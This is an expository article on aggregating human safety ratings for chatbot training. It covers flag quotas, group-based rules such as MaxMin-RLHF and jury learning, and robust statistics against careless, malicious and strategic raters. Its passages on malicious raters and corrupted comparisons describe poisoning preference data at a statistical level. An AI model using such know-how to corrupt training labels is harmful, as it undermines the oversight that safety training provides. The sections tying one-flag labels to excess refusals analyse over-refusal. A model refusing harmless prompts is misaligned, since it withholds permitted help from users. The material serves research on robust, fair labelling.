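The lowest possible quota is a single flag, which lets any one rater get an item labeled unsafe, even by mistake. If each rater independently flags 5% of safe items, the chance that a safe item gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, with three raters and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with ten. Adding raters therefore causes more safe items to be labeled unsafe under this rule, whereas it makes a majority vote more reliable.

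The table shows what a developer gains and loses with other quotas, assuming ten independent raters who each catch 30% of unsafe items.

| Flags needed | Safe items wrongly labelled "unsafe" | Unsafe items caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | under 0.001% | 5% |

Requiring two flags instead of one removes almost four-fifths of the false alarms but misses an eighth of the unsafe items that one flag would catch. If one item in ten is unsafe, nearly 80% of the items the one-flag rule labels "unsafe" are harmless.

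A model trained on such labels is likely to refuse too much. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, are most at risk because raters mistakenly flag them more often. Once each rater's error rate on a type of prompt passes 6.7%, a one-flag rule with ten raters will label most prompts of that type "unsafe". A classifier trained on these labels will learn to flag the whole type. If a chatbot's training relies on that classifier alone, refusals can rise sharply, as they did in the Qwen experiment.

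### Counting groups instead of people

A quota treats three scattered flags the same as three flags from people who share a risk. Some rules instead combine ratings within each group, then across groups. Suppose four of the ten raters belong to one group and rated the fasting plan 1, 4, 4 and 4. The other six rated it 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The group means are 3.25 and 0.33.

| Rule | Score | If 2 or more is unsafe |
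|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten raters | 1.5 | safe |
| Equal-weight average of the two groups | 1.79 | safe |
| Worst-group rule | 3.25 | unsafe |

Equal weighting changes little here because the smaller group already makes up 40% of the panel. It matters more when a group is small. If the smaller group had only 4 of 40 raters and the group means stayed the same, the ordinary mean would be 0.63, while the equal-weight average would still be 1.79. Each member of the smaller group would then count nine times as much as each member of the larger group.

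The worst-group rule uses the score of whichever group sees the most harm, regardless of the group's size. It follows the principle that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. Like the one-flag rule, which it applies to groups instead of individuals, it can be triggered by chance. Suppose 20 raters form five groups of four, and everyone has the same 30% chance of flagging an item. A majority of the 20 would flag it 2% of the time, but at least one group would have three or more flags 35% of the time. The label would then reflect a minority concern that doesn't exist. These false alarms are less likely when the groups are larger and more likely when there are more of them.

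### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group rule to chatbot training. The developer needs to specify only how many groups to look for, not who belongs to each. The method starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it updates the chatbot to raise whichever group's reward is currently lowest.

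The case for doing this rests partly on a theorem about training with a single reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a group's loss, compared with a chatbot trained for that group alone, is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the ratings and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. They call this an impossibility result, but no single chatbot can be ideal for two groups that want different things. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single chatbot, so it changes who bears the loss without eliminating it.

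Their experiments show how quickly a single reward model can stop reflecting a minority's preferences. The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Choices predicted correctly, majority | Choices predicted correctly, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
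| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 2 to 1, the reward model already predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. When the team trained chatbots at 10 to 1, the minority preferred the result to the original model only 45% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 60%, and the majority did slightly better too. The test used only 50 prompts, but the minority gained at least ten percentage points in all three pairs of groups.

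The majority didn't have to give up anything to satisfy these minorities. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Safety disputes are often harder to resolve. Suppose nine users in ten value the fasting plan at 1 and a refusal at 0, and the tenth values them the other way round. Under the worst-group rule without a drift limit, the chatbot gives each answer half the time. Average utility is then 0.5, although always giving the plan would achieve 0.9. If a cautious reply is worth 0.7 to everyone, the chatbot always gives that reply, and the loss in average utility falls from 0.4 to 0.2. How much protecting a minority lowers average utility therefore depends heavily on whether the chatbot can find a compromise.

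### Choosing a jury

Developers can also keep each rater's labels separate and decide later whose views should count. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes an early version of this approach, a model that predicts each rater's label. It matched or beat ordinary classifiers on seven subjective tasks. But its final label was still a majority vote over the predictions, so minority judgments were outvoted after prediction instead of before training.

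*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) replaces that last step. Its model predicts how each person in a dataset would score a new comment, using the text, the person's groups and what it has learned from their earlier ratings. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of those averages.

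Given the group means for the fasting plan, a jury of twelve with six seats for the smaller group would average 1.79 and pass the plan at a cut-off of 2. With seven seats for that group, the jury would average 2.03 and reject it. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A developer can use it to see how much a label depends on who is on the jury.

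"Jury Learning" tested its system on about 107,600 social media comments. Five people from a pool of about 17,000 scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier trained on combined labels missed individual scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about each rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also identifying the individual rater reduced it to 0.61. The standard classifier's error was larger for Black raters (1.12) than for White raters (0.87). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

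The team then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and other platforms to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. Proportionally, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, 13.6% of decisions differed from the standard classifier's, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. The new juries probably don't account for all of that change, because jury learning predicts scores better than the standard classifier even with the original mix of raters.

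### Asking the people a text targets

A fixed jury may suit some items and not others. Gordon and colleagues let developers vary the jury's makeup by topic, but someone has to write the conditions. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automate this for offensive posts. One model predicts which group a post targets, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these people bear the harm and are often better able to recognise it.

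The second model uses the text, a rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online life. On the same dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, its predictions of the targeted group's average score were off by 0.59 points, against 0.76 for a baseline model with no information about the raters. For posts the group found at least slightly offensive, the errors were 0.80 and 0.96. The model also predicted disagreement within the targeted group better than the baseline did. A developer could use those predictions to send contested posts to human moderators instead of treating the group as if it had one opinion.

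Finding the right group is harder. In a check of 100 posts, the first model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. An error at this stage leaves the decision to people with no special stake in the post.

For chatbot safety, the larger difficulty is that many harmful answers don't target anyone. The fasting plan doesn't mention people with eating disorders, so a model trained to spot insults would be unlikely to identify them. The developer would first need to predict who is likely to get hurt, which is much of what the safety label was supposed to establish.

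### Adding minority rules to the majority's

Oesterling and colleagues studied what majority voting removes, using models that infer the rule each rater seems to follow. Each of these annotator policy models is a list of conditions, such as "the user states a falsehood as fact and the chatbot changes the subject", and an item counts as unsafe if it meets any of them. They fitted one list to the majority label of all raters in DICES and a separate list for each demographic group to the majority label within that group. They then counted how many of the conversations that a group considered unsafe but the overall majority passed were explained by the extra conditions in the group's list.

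Most groups had extra conditions that identified conversations on which they disagreed with the majority. A classifier trained on majority labels would not learn these conditions. They explained a sizable part of the disagreement for smaller groups, but less for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with college degrees. These were the largest groups in their categories, and the overall majority already reflected their views. Some differences concerned subtle points of chatbot behaviour. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot answered warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

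Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the extra conditions of underrepresented groups to the majority's list. A developer can easily inspect the combined list and see which concern each group added. But since meeting any one condition is enough to flag a conversation, this again gives every group a veto. If ten groups each added conditions that wrongly flagged 2% of safe conversations, and the errors didn't overlap, those additions would wrongly flag 20% in total. Oesterling and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms their remedy causes or train a chatbot with it. They suggest that social choice theory could supply a fairer way to combine the lists.

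### Whether demographic groups predict ratings

All group-based rules assume that the groups capture relevant differences between raters, and the evidence for demographic groups is mixed. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES. Telling the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly. Giving it an identifier for each rater, which let it learn from that person's other ratings, helped much more, and adding demographics to the identifier didn't improve the predictions further. For raters who hadn't appeared in training, demographics barely helped.

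The small gain from demographics was also misleading. It came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so a description such as "Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" identified a single rater. When many raters shared a description, it added little.

Fleisig and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Adding demographics to the text reduced their model's average error from 0.88 to 0.79, while adding identifiers raised it to 0.92. They suspect that their model made poor use of identifiers, which is plausible because Gordon and colleagues got large gains from them on the same data. The name-tag effect may also explain part of their result. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so a full profile nearly always identified one person. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, no better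 than the text alone.

The best reply is that a group rule doesn't have to predict individual ratings, because a developer can recruit members of a group, collect their actual ratings and give those ratings more weight. Small average differences can still matter, as in the image study where panels from different groups disagreed on 5 to 6% of labels. Knowing that someone is Black may help little in predicting that person's next rating, even though a classifier trained on combined labels serves Black raters worse on average. This reply supports collecting ratings from more kinds of people, but not asking a language model to play a demographic group and treating its answers as the group's opinion.

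Developers can also group raters by traits other than demographics. In the experiment by Fleisig and colleagues, a survey about online experiences predicted ratings as well as demographics did, and was less intrusive. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) looks at what people reveal about their attitudes, relationships and past experiences. For the fasting plan, a question about eating disorders would probably be more useful than one about age.

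Developers can also group raters by how they rate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes clustering raters who tend to agree and training one model per cluster. This outperformed both majority labels and a separate model for every rater, which needed more computing. But people who rate alike don't necessarily face the same risks. Some may be strict, and others may be clicking the top score without reading. A worst-group rule would let such a cluster decide every label, so using that rule with learned groups is dangerous unless the developer has first dealt with careless raters.

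### Who chooses the groups

The same ratings can produce opposite labels under different groupings. Suppose the developer divides the ten raters by age instead, and the younger five gave 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4 while the older five gave 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4. The group means are 1.8 and 1.2, so the worst-group rule returns 1.8 and passes the fasting plan at a cut-off of 2. With the first grouping, it returned 3.25, which is above the cut-off.

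A developer could exploit this by trying several groupings and keeping the one that gives the answer they prefer. Gordon and colleagues accept that someone could use jury learning to exclude a relevant group, or to build a racist classifier by seating racist jurors. They recommend publishing the composition of each jury and letting outsiders test alternatives.

They defend explicit choice on the grounds that developers can't avoid choosing. A majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever signed up for the work. In the toxicity dataset that jury was 74% White, and nobody had argued for that proportion. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling. They also criticise the coarse categories that many projects use, such as two genders or a handful of races. Finer categories would describe people better, but they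 would leave fewer raters in each group, making a worst-group rule more likely to react to chance variation in the ratings.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests taking part of the choice away from developers. Organisers could select a representative sample of everyone the system affects, as they do for citizens' assemblies. Alternatively, those affected could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. These procedures would make the panel more legitimate, but they wouldn't settle how much weight a small group should get within it. Even on a perfectly representative panel of 100, the other 97 members can outvote the three who face a rare danger.

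### When a minority wants fewer restrictions

Sometimes the minority is the group that sees no harm, but many of these rules are based on the assumption that protecting a minority means flagging more. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which raters were less likely to call a post in African-American English offensive once they knew that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Raters who don't know the dialect can therefore get harmless posts removed, and the people who write those posts are harmed most.

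Suppose seven of ten raters flag a post written in a dialect, and the three who speak the dialect don't. A majority vote labels the post "unsafe", and lowering the quota makes that label harder to avoid. With a quota of 20%, at least eight of the ten would have to pass the post. The worst-group rule also labels it "unsafe", because the seven report more harm. The remedy of Oesterling and colleagues can't help either, because appended conditions can add an "unsafe" label but never remove one.

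Rules that replace the majority's judgment can make the outcome more lenient as well as stricter. If the model by Fleisig and colleagues correctly identifies the dialect's speakers as the people concerned, it can predict a lower score than the majority gave. A jury with enough seats for those speakers would also judge the post acceptable. MaxMin-RLHF can protect a group from needless refusals if its raters compare answers with refusals.

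A developer who uses harm scores can do the same by asking raters to score the harm of both serving the answer and refusing. For the fasting plan, the worst group's score for serving the answer is 3.25. If no group scores the harm of refusing above 2, the worst-group rule results in a refusal. But suppose a third group fasts for religious reasons and will do so with or without advice. If its members score the harm of refusing at 3.5 and the harm of serving the plan at 1, the rule results in serving the plan.

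## Careless and malicious raters

If a rule lets a few raters change a label, raters who aren't judging the item at all can change it too. A careless rater may click through without reading. A malicious one may want a harmful answer labelled safe, or just want to damage the model. Strategic raters, who exaggerate a sincere opinion, are a separate problem.

Statisticians describe careless and malicious ratings with the same model, called contamination. A share ε of the ratings can take any value, the rest are honest, and the developer doesn't know which are which.

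### Breakdown points

A rating's influence is how far the result moves when that rating changes. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted ratings that can move the result arbitrarily far. Both are easiest to understand when scores have no upper limit.

Raising one of ten scores by 1,000 raises the mean by 100, and a larger increase would raise it further. A single bad rating can therefore move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 10% with ten raters and approaches zero as the panel grows.

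The median of ten scores depends on the fifth and sixth in the sorted list. If four of the scores are corrupt and enormous, the fifth and sixth are still honest, but if five are, the sixth is corrupt. The breakdown point is therefore 50%. No reasonable rule can do better, because once half the ratings are corrupt, no one can tell from the list which half is honest.

A trimmed mean discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest scores and averages the others. For *n* scores sorted from lowest to highest, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, write it as

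(x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f).

If *f* ratings are enormous, the rule discards them all, but if *f* + 1 are enormous, one stays in the average. The breakdown point is therefore (*f* + 1)/*n*. With ten raters, it is 20% if the developer discards one rating from each end and 40% if the developer discards three. Discarding none gives the ordinary mean, and discarding four from each end gives the median.

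### Scales with a top and a bottom

These figures make the mean look much worse than it is for safety ratings, because on a 0–4 scale one rater in ten can move the mean by at most 0.4. The table shows how the fasting plan's aggregate ratings change if one or two of the raters who gave it a 0 give it a 4 instead.

| Rule | Original scores | One 0 becomes 4 | Two 0s become 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
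| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1.38 | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Upper median (sixth score) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The second change moves the upper median by three points. The sorted list is then 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. A developer who takes the fifth score gets 1, one who takes the sixth gets 4, and one who averages the two gets 2.5.

Heavy trimming also makes some ratings more influential. When the developer discards three scores from each end, only four remain, and each has a quarter of the weight. Changing one 0 to a 4 then moves the result by one point, two and a half times as far as it moves the mean.

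On this scale, corrupting a share ε of the ratings can move the mean by at most 4ε. The median has no such guarantee, and it is least robust on polarised items. If half the raters give a 0 and half give a 4, one more rater can move the median from one end of the scale to the other, however large the panel is. The median does better than the mean when honest scores lie close together. If eight raters give a 1 and two careless ones give a 4, the mean is 1.6 but the median is still 1.

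Random clicking also distorts only soft labels, whereas a deliberate attack can change majority labels too. Suppose a fifth of a very large panel chooses "safe" or "unsafe" by coin toss. If a share *p* of the honest raters flag an item, its soft label is 0.8*p* + 0.1. The fasting plan's soft label rises from 30% to 34%, and an item that no honest rater flags gets 10%. The majority label stays the same, because 0.8*p* + 0.1 is above one half exactly when *p* is. But if the same fifth always votes "unsafe", the majority label becomes "unsafe" for any item that more than 37.5% of honest raters flag.

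### Items with few raters

Guarantees that depend on the share of bad ratings help little when an item has only one or two raters, because a single malicious account may be the majority. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study this problem for systems such as content moderation, where each person scores only a few items out of a huge number. They instead require that removing any one voter change no item's score by more than a chosen limit *L*, so a group of *F* malicious voters can move a score by at most *F* × *L*.

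Neither the mean nor the median meets this standard. If an item has one rater, both rules return that rater's score. If scores are unlimited, the mean also fails in larger groups, because one rater can produce any average they like. On a 0–4 scale the effect is limited but still large for small panels. If two raters give 0 and a third gives 4, the mean rises from 0 to 1.33. The median fails in a group of any size if raters are evenly split. Suppose equal numbers give 0 and 2*L*, and the tie is broken at 0, as in the proof. One more rating of 2*L* then moves the median from 0 to 2*L*.

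Allouah and colleagues propose the quadratically regularised median, which is the value of *z* that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − xₙ|,

where xₙ is the score from rater *n*. The sum is the absolute loss that gives the ordinary median. The first term is a penalty for moving away from zero. Setting the slope to zero gives

z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z),

unless *z* lands exactly on someone's score. Adding or removing a rater changes the difference in brackets by at most 1, however extreme the score, so *z* changes by at most *L*.

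With *L* = 0.1, the fasting plan gets 0.2, because six scores lie above that value and four below. A single rater who gives a 4 produces a result of only 0.1, and a result of 4 requires 40 raters who all give a 4. With *L* at 0.5 or more, the fasting plan gets its ordinary median of 1.

The penalty pulls every result towards 0, which means "harmless" on this scale, so a lone rater who notices a real danger has little effect on the label. A developer could replace z² with (z − c)² to pull results towards some other score *c*. Choosing *c* means deciding what score to assume for an answer that almost nobody has rated.

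The same team also built a mean with this protection. It limits how far each score can lie from the regularised median, and relaxes that limit as more people vote. If scores run from −2 to 2 and *L* is 0.1, the protected mean equals the ordinary mean once 160 people have voted. In a simulation with 150 voters and 300 items, a full system built from these parts withstood malicious voters better with *L* = 0.1 than with no limit, and was only slightly less accurate when there were none. But with a smaller *L*, the system needs more voters to recover even a unanimous opinion, which is a problem when each item gets the usual three to five ratings.

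### When dissent looks like carelessness

Robust rules limit the effect of unusual ratings, and a sincere minority's ratings are unusual by definition. Discarding 30% of the scores from each end of the fasting plan's list leaves 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. This removes all three 4s, and the scores alone don't show whether those were careless clicks or the only warning of a serious danger.

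The average of the sincere ratings is 0.43 if the three raters were careless, since only the other seven count, and 1.5 if the three were sincere. The list of ratings is the same in both cases, so any given rule has to return the same answer for both.

| Rule | Result | Error if the 4s are careless | Error if the 4s are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
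| Median | 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

The two honest averages are 1.07 apart, so any result must be at least 0.54 away from one of them. A developer can choose which mistake to risk, but no formula can avoid both. The median happens to come close to the best compromise here.

### What the impossibility results prove

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this argument into a theorem. They study training in which many machines each send a central server an update based on their own data. "Byzantine" machines can send anything. The machines correspond to raters and their updates to ratings.

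The proof compares two situations. In one, all the machines are honest but a share δ of them hold unusual data. In the other, that share consists of attackers who send the same updates. The algorithm receives identical updates in both situations, so it makes a large error in at least one. For a simple average, the worst-case squared error is at least δζ²/4, where ζ² is the most that honest inputs may vary. If δ is 0.3 and ζ² is 2.85, the variance of the ten scores, the worst-case error is at least 0.46, slightly less than the 0.54 found directly. If honest inputs are identical, ζ² is zero and so is the lower bound.

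Karimireddy and colleagues also show that robust rules can lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using 20 honest machines, with some digits much rarer than others. When the machines held different kinds of data, averaging their updates gave 98.8% accuracy, while taking the median gave 80.4%. The lower figure corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. Averaging the updates in random pairs before taking the median raised accuracy to 95.6%. However, one bad update spoils its whole pair, so pairing can double the share of bad inputs.

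In another test, five of 25 machines copied an honest one. No filter can detect such copies, because the original is genuine. Averaging gave 92.7% accuracy, and the median gave 64.3%. For safety ratings, the equivalent would be a group of fake accounts that repeat the scores of one sincere but extreme rater.

*Fixing by Mixing* shows that if *f* of *n* inputs may be bad, no rule can guarantee a squared error below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) times the variance of the honest inputs. For three bad raters in ten, the factor is 0.75. When few inputs are bad, the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit. The median doesn't, because it can differ from the average even when every rating is honest, as it does for the fasting plan.

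Allouah and colleagues improve rules such as the median by first replacing each input with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest neighbours, including itself. With *f* = 3, each 0 and each 1 on the fasting plan becomes 0.43, and each 4 becomes 2.14. The median is then 0.43, exactly the average of the seven ratings that weren't 4. This method has the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor, but it removes the minority more thoroughly than trimming does.

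Honest disagreement also lowers the share of bad inputs that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that this share, the breakdown point, falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how quickly honest machines' updates diverge as the model moves away from its best setting. The limit is a third of the machines at B = 1 and a sixth at B = 2. The proof again uses two situations that the algorithm can't tell apart.

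These theorems are sound, but they don't prove that robustness and minority protection are incompatible in general. They apply only when the algorithm sees nothing but the inputs. Any further evidence about who is careless can distinguish the two situations, and the argument then fails. The theorems also take the honest average as the target, so their formulas don't directly apply when a developer wants to protect the worst-affected group.

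Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a much broader claim, which they call the alignment trilemma: no system trained on human feedback can represent diverse values, withstand attacks and remain practical to compute all at once. They write that combining the first two takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the complexity of the context. The paper contains only an informal statement of this result and rough estimates of the computation required, although they say that they prove it, and its limitations section calls these "complexity sketches".

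Sahoo and colleagues' definition of representing people is also weak. It requires only that the system's estimate of a policy's value be close to the population's average. Suppose 97 people in 100 value the fasting plan at 1 and three value it at 0. An estimate of 0.97 would be perfectly representative, even if the chatbot then gave the plan to all 100. Estimating an average isn't especially hard either. About 1,540 randomly chosen raters are enough to estimate the mean score of one answer to within 0.1 on a 0–4 scale with 95% confidence, however large the population is. The trilemma may describe a real practical tension, but the paper hasn't shown that it always holds.

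### Corrupted comparisons

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker arbitrarily change a share ε of the comparisons used to train reward models. It studies several interacting agents, each with its own preferences, and measures how much an agent could still gain if it alone changed its behaviour.

If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour, this error grows almost in proportion to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways in which one agent could depart from it, the error bound is weaker and grows with √ε. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% then halves the bound instead of cutting it to about a quarter. For the stronger result, the method fits a Bradley-Terry model while leaving out the comparisons that fit worst.

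Nika and colleagues estimate a separate reward for each agent, so one agent's disagreement with the others doesn't count as corruption. Standard chatbot training fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons, so discarding the comparisons that fit worst would tend to discard those from raters in the minority. Nika and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, which isn't true of a large language model.

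*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies training that aims to improve the worst outcomes rather than the average one. It assumes an attacker may flip up to *C* of the *K* comparison labels. The method gives less weight to a comparison when the model is highly uncertain about the features involved, and it sets this weight without using the comparison's label. This limits how much one flipped label can change the reward.

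The guarantee on total loss has two main parts. One comes from ordinary noise and grows with √(*K*/α), where α is the share of worst outcomes that training focuses on. The other comes from flipped labels and grows with *C*/α. Focusing on the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the average multiplies the noise part by about 4.5 and the flipped-label part by 20. If the same holds for chatbots, bad labels matter more in safety training than elsewhere, because safety training mostly concerns rare, severe outcomes.

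In simulations with four kinds of attack, Ni and Lai's weighting consistently reduced losses compared with an unweighted version of the method. But they assume that a single true reward produced all the honest labels. Their weighting also reduces the effect of honest comparisons about unfamiliar subjects, so if fasting plans are rare in the data, the first raters to warn about them will have less influence.

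### Weighting raters by their records

A developer who has each rater's scores on many items can estimate who is reliable. The standard method dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows.

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and work out how often each rater flags unsafe items and how often they flag safe ones.
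3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the chance that each item is unsafe, giving each vote the weight that the rater's record justifies.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose, as in the earlier quota example, that 10% of answers are unsafe, and that the seven raters who rated the fasting plan safe each catch 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. Each of their "safe" votes multiplies the odds of harm by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. If the three who flagged the plan flag half of the safe answers and half of the unsafe ones, their votes leave the odds unchanged, and the chance of harm is 0.03%. If those three instead catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, each flag multiplies the odds by 18, and the chance of harm is 60%. Votes from a rater who consistently lies can also be useful, because the method counts that person's flags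 as evidence of safety.

This improves on trimming, which treats every 4 alike whoever gave it. But the method assumes that each item has one true label, so it can treat the majority's standard as correct and rate people who apply a different one as inaccurate. Suppose ten raters judge 1,000 answers. All of them flag 100 answers, nobody flags 700, and three strict raters alone flag the other 200. The majority vote provisionally labels those 200 "safe". The second step therefore calculates that the strict raters wrongly flag 200 of 900 safe answers, or 22%, while the other seven make no mistakes. The third step keeps the "safe" label on all 200, and the method stops.

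A later method, MACE, estimates whether each rating came from judging the item or from a spamming strategy. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared both methods with plain vote shares by training classifiers on the resulting soft labels. Both methods produced significantly better classifiers than vote shares for toxic comments, but much worse ones for inferring whether one sentence follows from another and for finding medical relationships in text. Combining the soft labels from several methods gave the most consistent results.

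The result on toxic comments is less reassuring than it looks. The dataset's creators recruited the raters for the training labels partly to include African American and LGBTQ people, while the test labels came from a general crowd. A method that gives less weight to unusual judgments might score well only because it moves the labels towards the general crowd's opinion. Wright and Augenstein suggest that it might instead score well because this task had far more ratings to learn from.

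### Learning the weights from a target

Developers can also train a model to predict a chosen target from the ratings. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, using ten AI judges that each scored answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or harmlessness. The target was a simulated human score, which a language model produced while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive.

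| Method | Share of variation in the target explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35% |
| Mean of ten judges | 50% |
| Simple linear adjustment | 54% |
| Small neural network | 58% |

The learned aggregator beat plain averaging, but a linear adjustment achieved more than half of that gain. The team then distorted the judges' scores, such as by making judges too harsh or too generous. Plain averaging lost up to 40% of its performance, while the learned aggregators stayed relatively stable. But these distortions kept each judge's scores in the same order, and the performance measure penalises a shift in scale even when the order is right. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the aggregators handle judges who are wrong about which answers are harmful.

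Corrupting the target was more damaging, because a learned aggregator can correct for bad judges only if it has good examples of the right answer. With random noise in 30% of the simulated raters, the aggregator still explained over 50% of the variation, but it explained less than 40% when half of them avoided the ends of the scale.

The weights also depend on what the aggregator is trained to predict. Sprejer and colleagues note that the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to predicting overall preference, and they warn against overlooking critical dimensions. Most answers in a general dataset are probably harmless, so a harmlessness score rarely helps to predict which ones people like. An aggregator trained to predict overall preference could learn to ignore the one judge that matters for the fasting plan.

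### Speed, repetition and reasons

Many developers screen raters before they combine any ratings. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues measured how long each rater took per conversation and how often each took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, which was 120 seconds. They also looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label. Based on these checks and a review of the raters' work, they removed 19 of 123 raters (15%) from one part of the dataset. They removed 13 of 173 from the other part.

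Checks for completion time and repeated answers use evidence that the scores on a single item can't provide. Someone who spends 20 seconds on a task that usually takes two minutes probably isn't reading, whatever score they give. But these checks can also flag sincere raters, since an experienced rater may be fast and a very tolerant one may find all 350 conversations acceptable. A malicious rater can pass both checks by working slowly and varying their answers.

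Screening also changes who is on the panel. The published totals imply that 14 of the 19 removed raters were men, so the team removed 23% of the men and 8% of the women, and the share of women rose from 50% to 55%. The numbers are small, and the men may well have been less careful. But if a screen removes more of one group and that group rates differently, the labels change too. A developer can check for this by comparing the panel and its labels before and after screening.

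Patterns across items can separate random clicking from a shared point of view. Suppose three raters each flag 30% of 350 conversations. If they click at random, all three will flag the same conversation about nine times (0.3³ × 350). If they apply exactly the same standard, all three will flag the same 105 conversations. Real raters who share a concern should fall in between, but well above nine. A method that compares raters only with the majority misses this difference, because both kinds of rater often disagree with the majority.

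Agreement within a minority of raters doesn't prove that they are sincere, since malicious accounts can coordinate. It also matters what they disagree with the majority about. Raters who consistently flag answers about extreme diets and rate everything else normally look like people with a particular concern, while accounts that all flag answers about one company's products look more like a campaign.

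A developer can also ask raters to explain extreme scores. If the three who gave the fasting plan a 4 each write that someone with an eating disorder might follow it, the developer has good reason to keep their ratings. A blank or generic explanation is weaker evidence of carelessness, because some careful raters write little. Careless raters can also ask a chatbot to write a convincing explanation.

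## Strategic raters

A strategic rater knows or guesses how the developer combines ratings, and misreports to move the label or the trained model towards what they want. Unlike a malicious rater, they have a sincere opinion about the item and lie only when lying helps them. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) place this "strategic noise" between random error and deliberate sabotage. A developer can sometimes choose a way of combining ratings that gives raters nothing to gain by lying, but this wouldn't stop someone from clicking at random.

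### Exaggeration under the mean

Suppose one of the three raters who gave the fasting plan a 1 expects the mean to be 1.5. That rater can pull it to 1.4, closer to what they believe, by reporting 0 instead. If all three do this, the mean falls to 1.2. Then nobody can gain by changing their score, because the seven raters who want a lower result already report 0 and the three who want a higher one already report 4.

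Every rater now reports 0 or 4, so the five-point scale has become a yes-or-no vote, and the mean of 1.2 is the share of 4s multiplied by 4. The mean moved little because most of these raters' sincere ratings were already 0 or 4. But exaggeration can distort the spread of ratings even when the mean stays the same. If five raters believe 1 and five believe 3, the first group will report 0 and the second 4. The mean is 2 either way, but the stored ratings show a panel split between "harmless" and "severe" when the real disagreement was mild.

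### Why lying doesn't pay under the median

The fifth of the ten sorted scores, called the lower median, is 1. If a rater who believes the score should be 1 reports 0, the lower median drops to 0, away from what they want.

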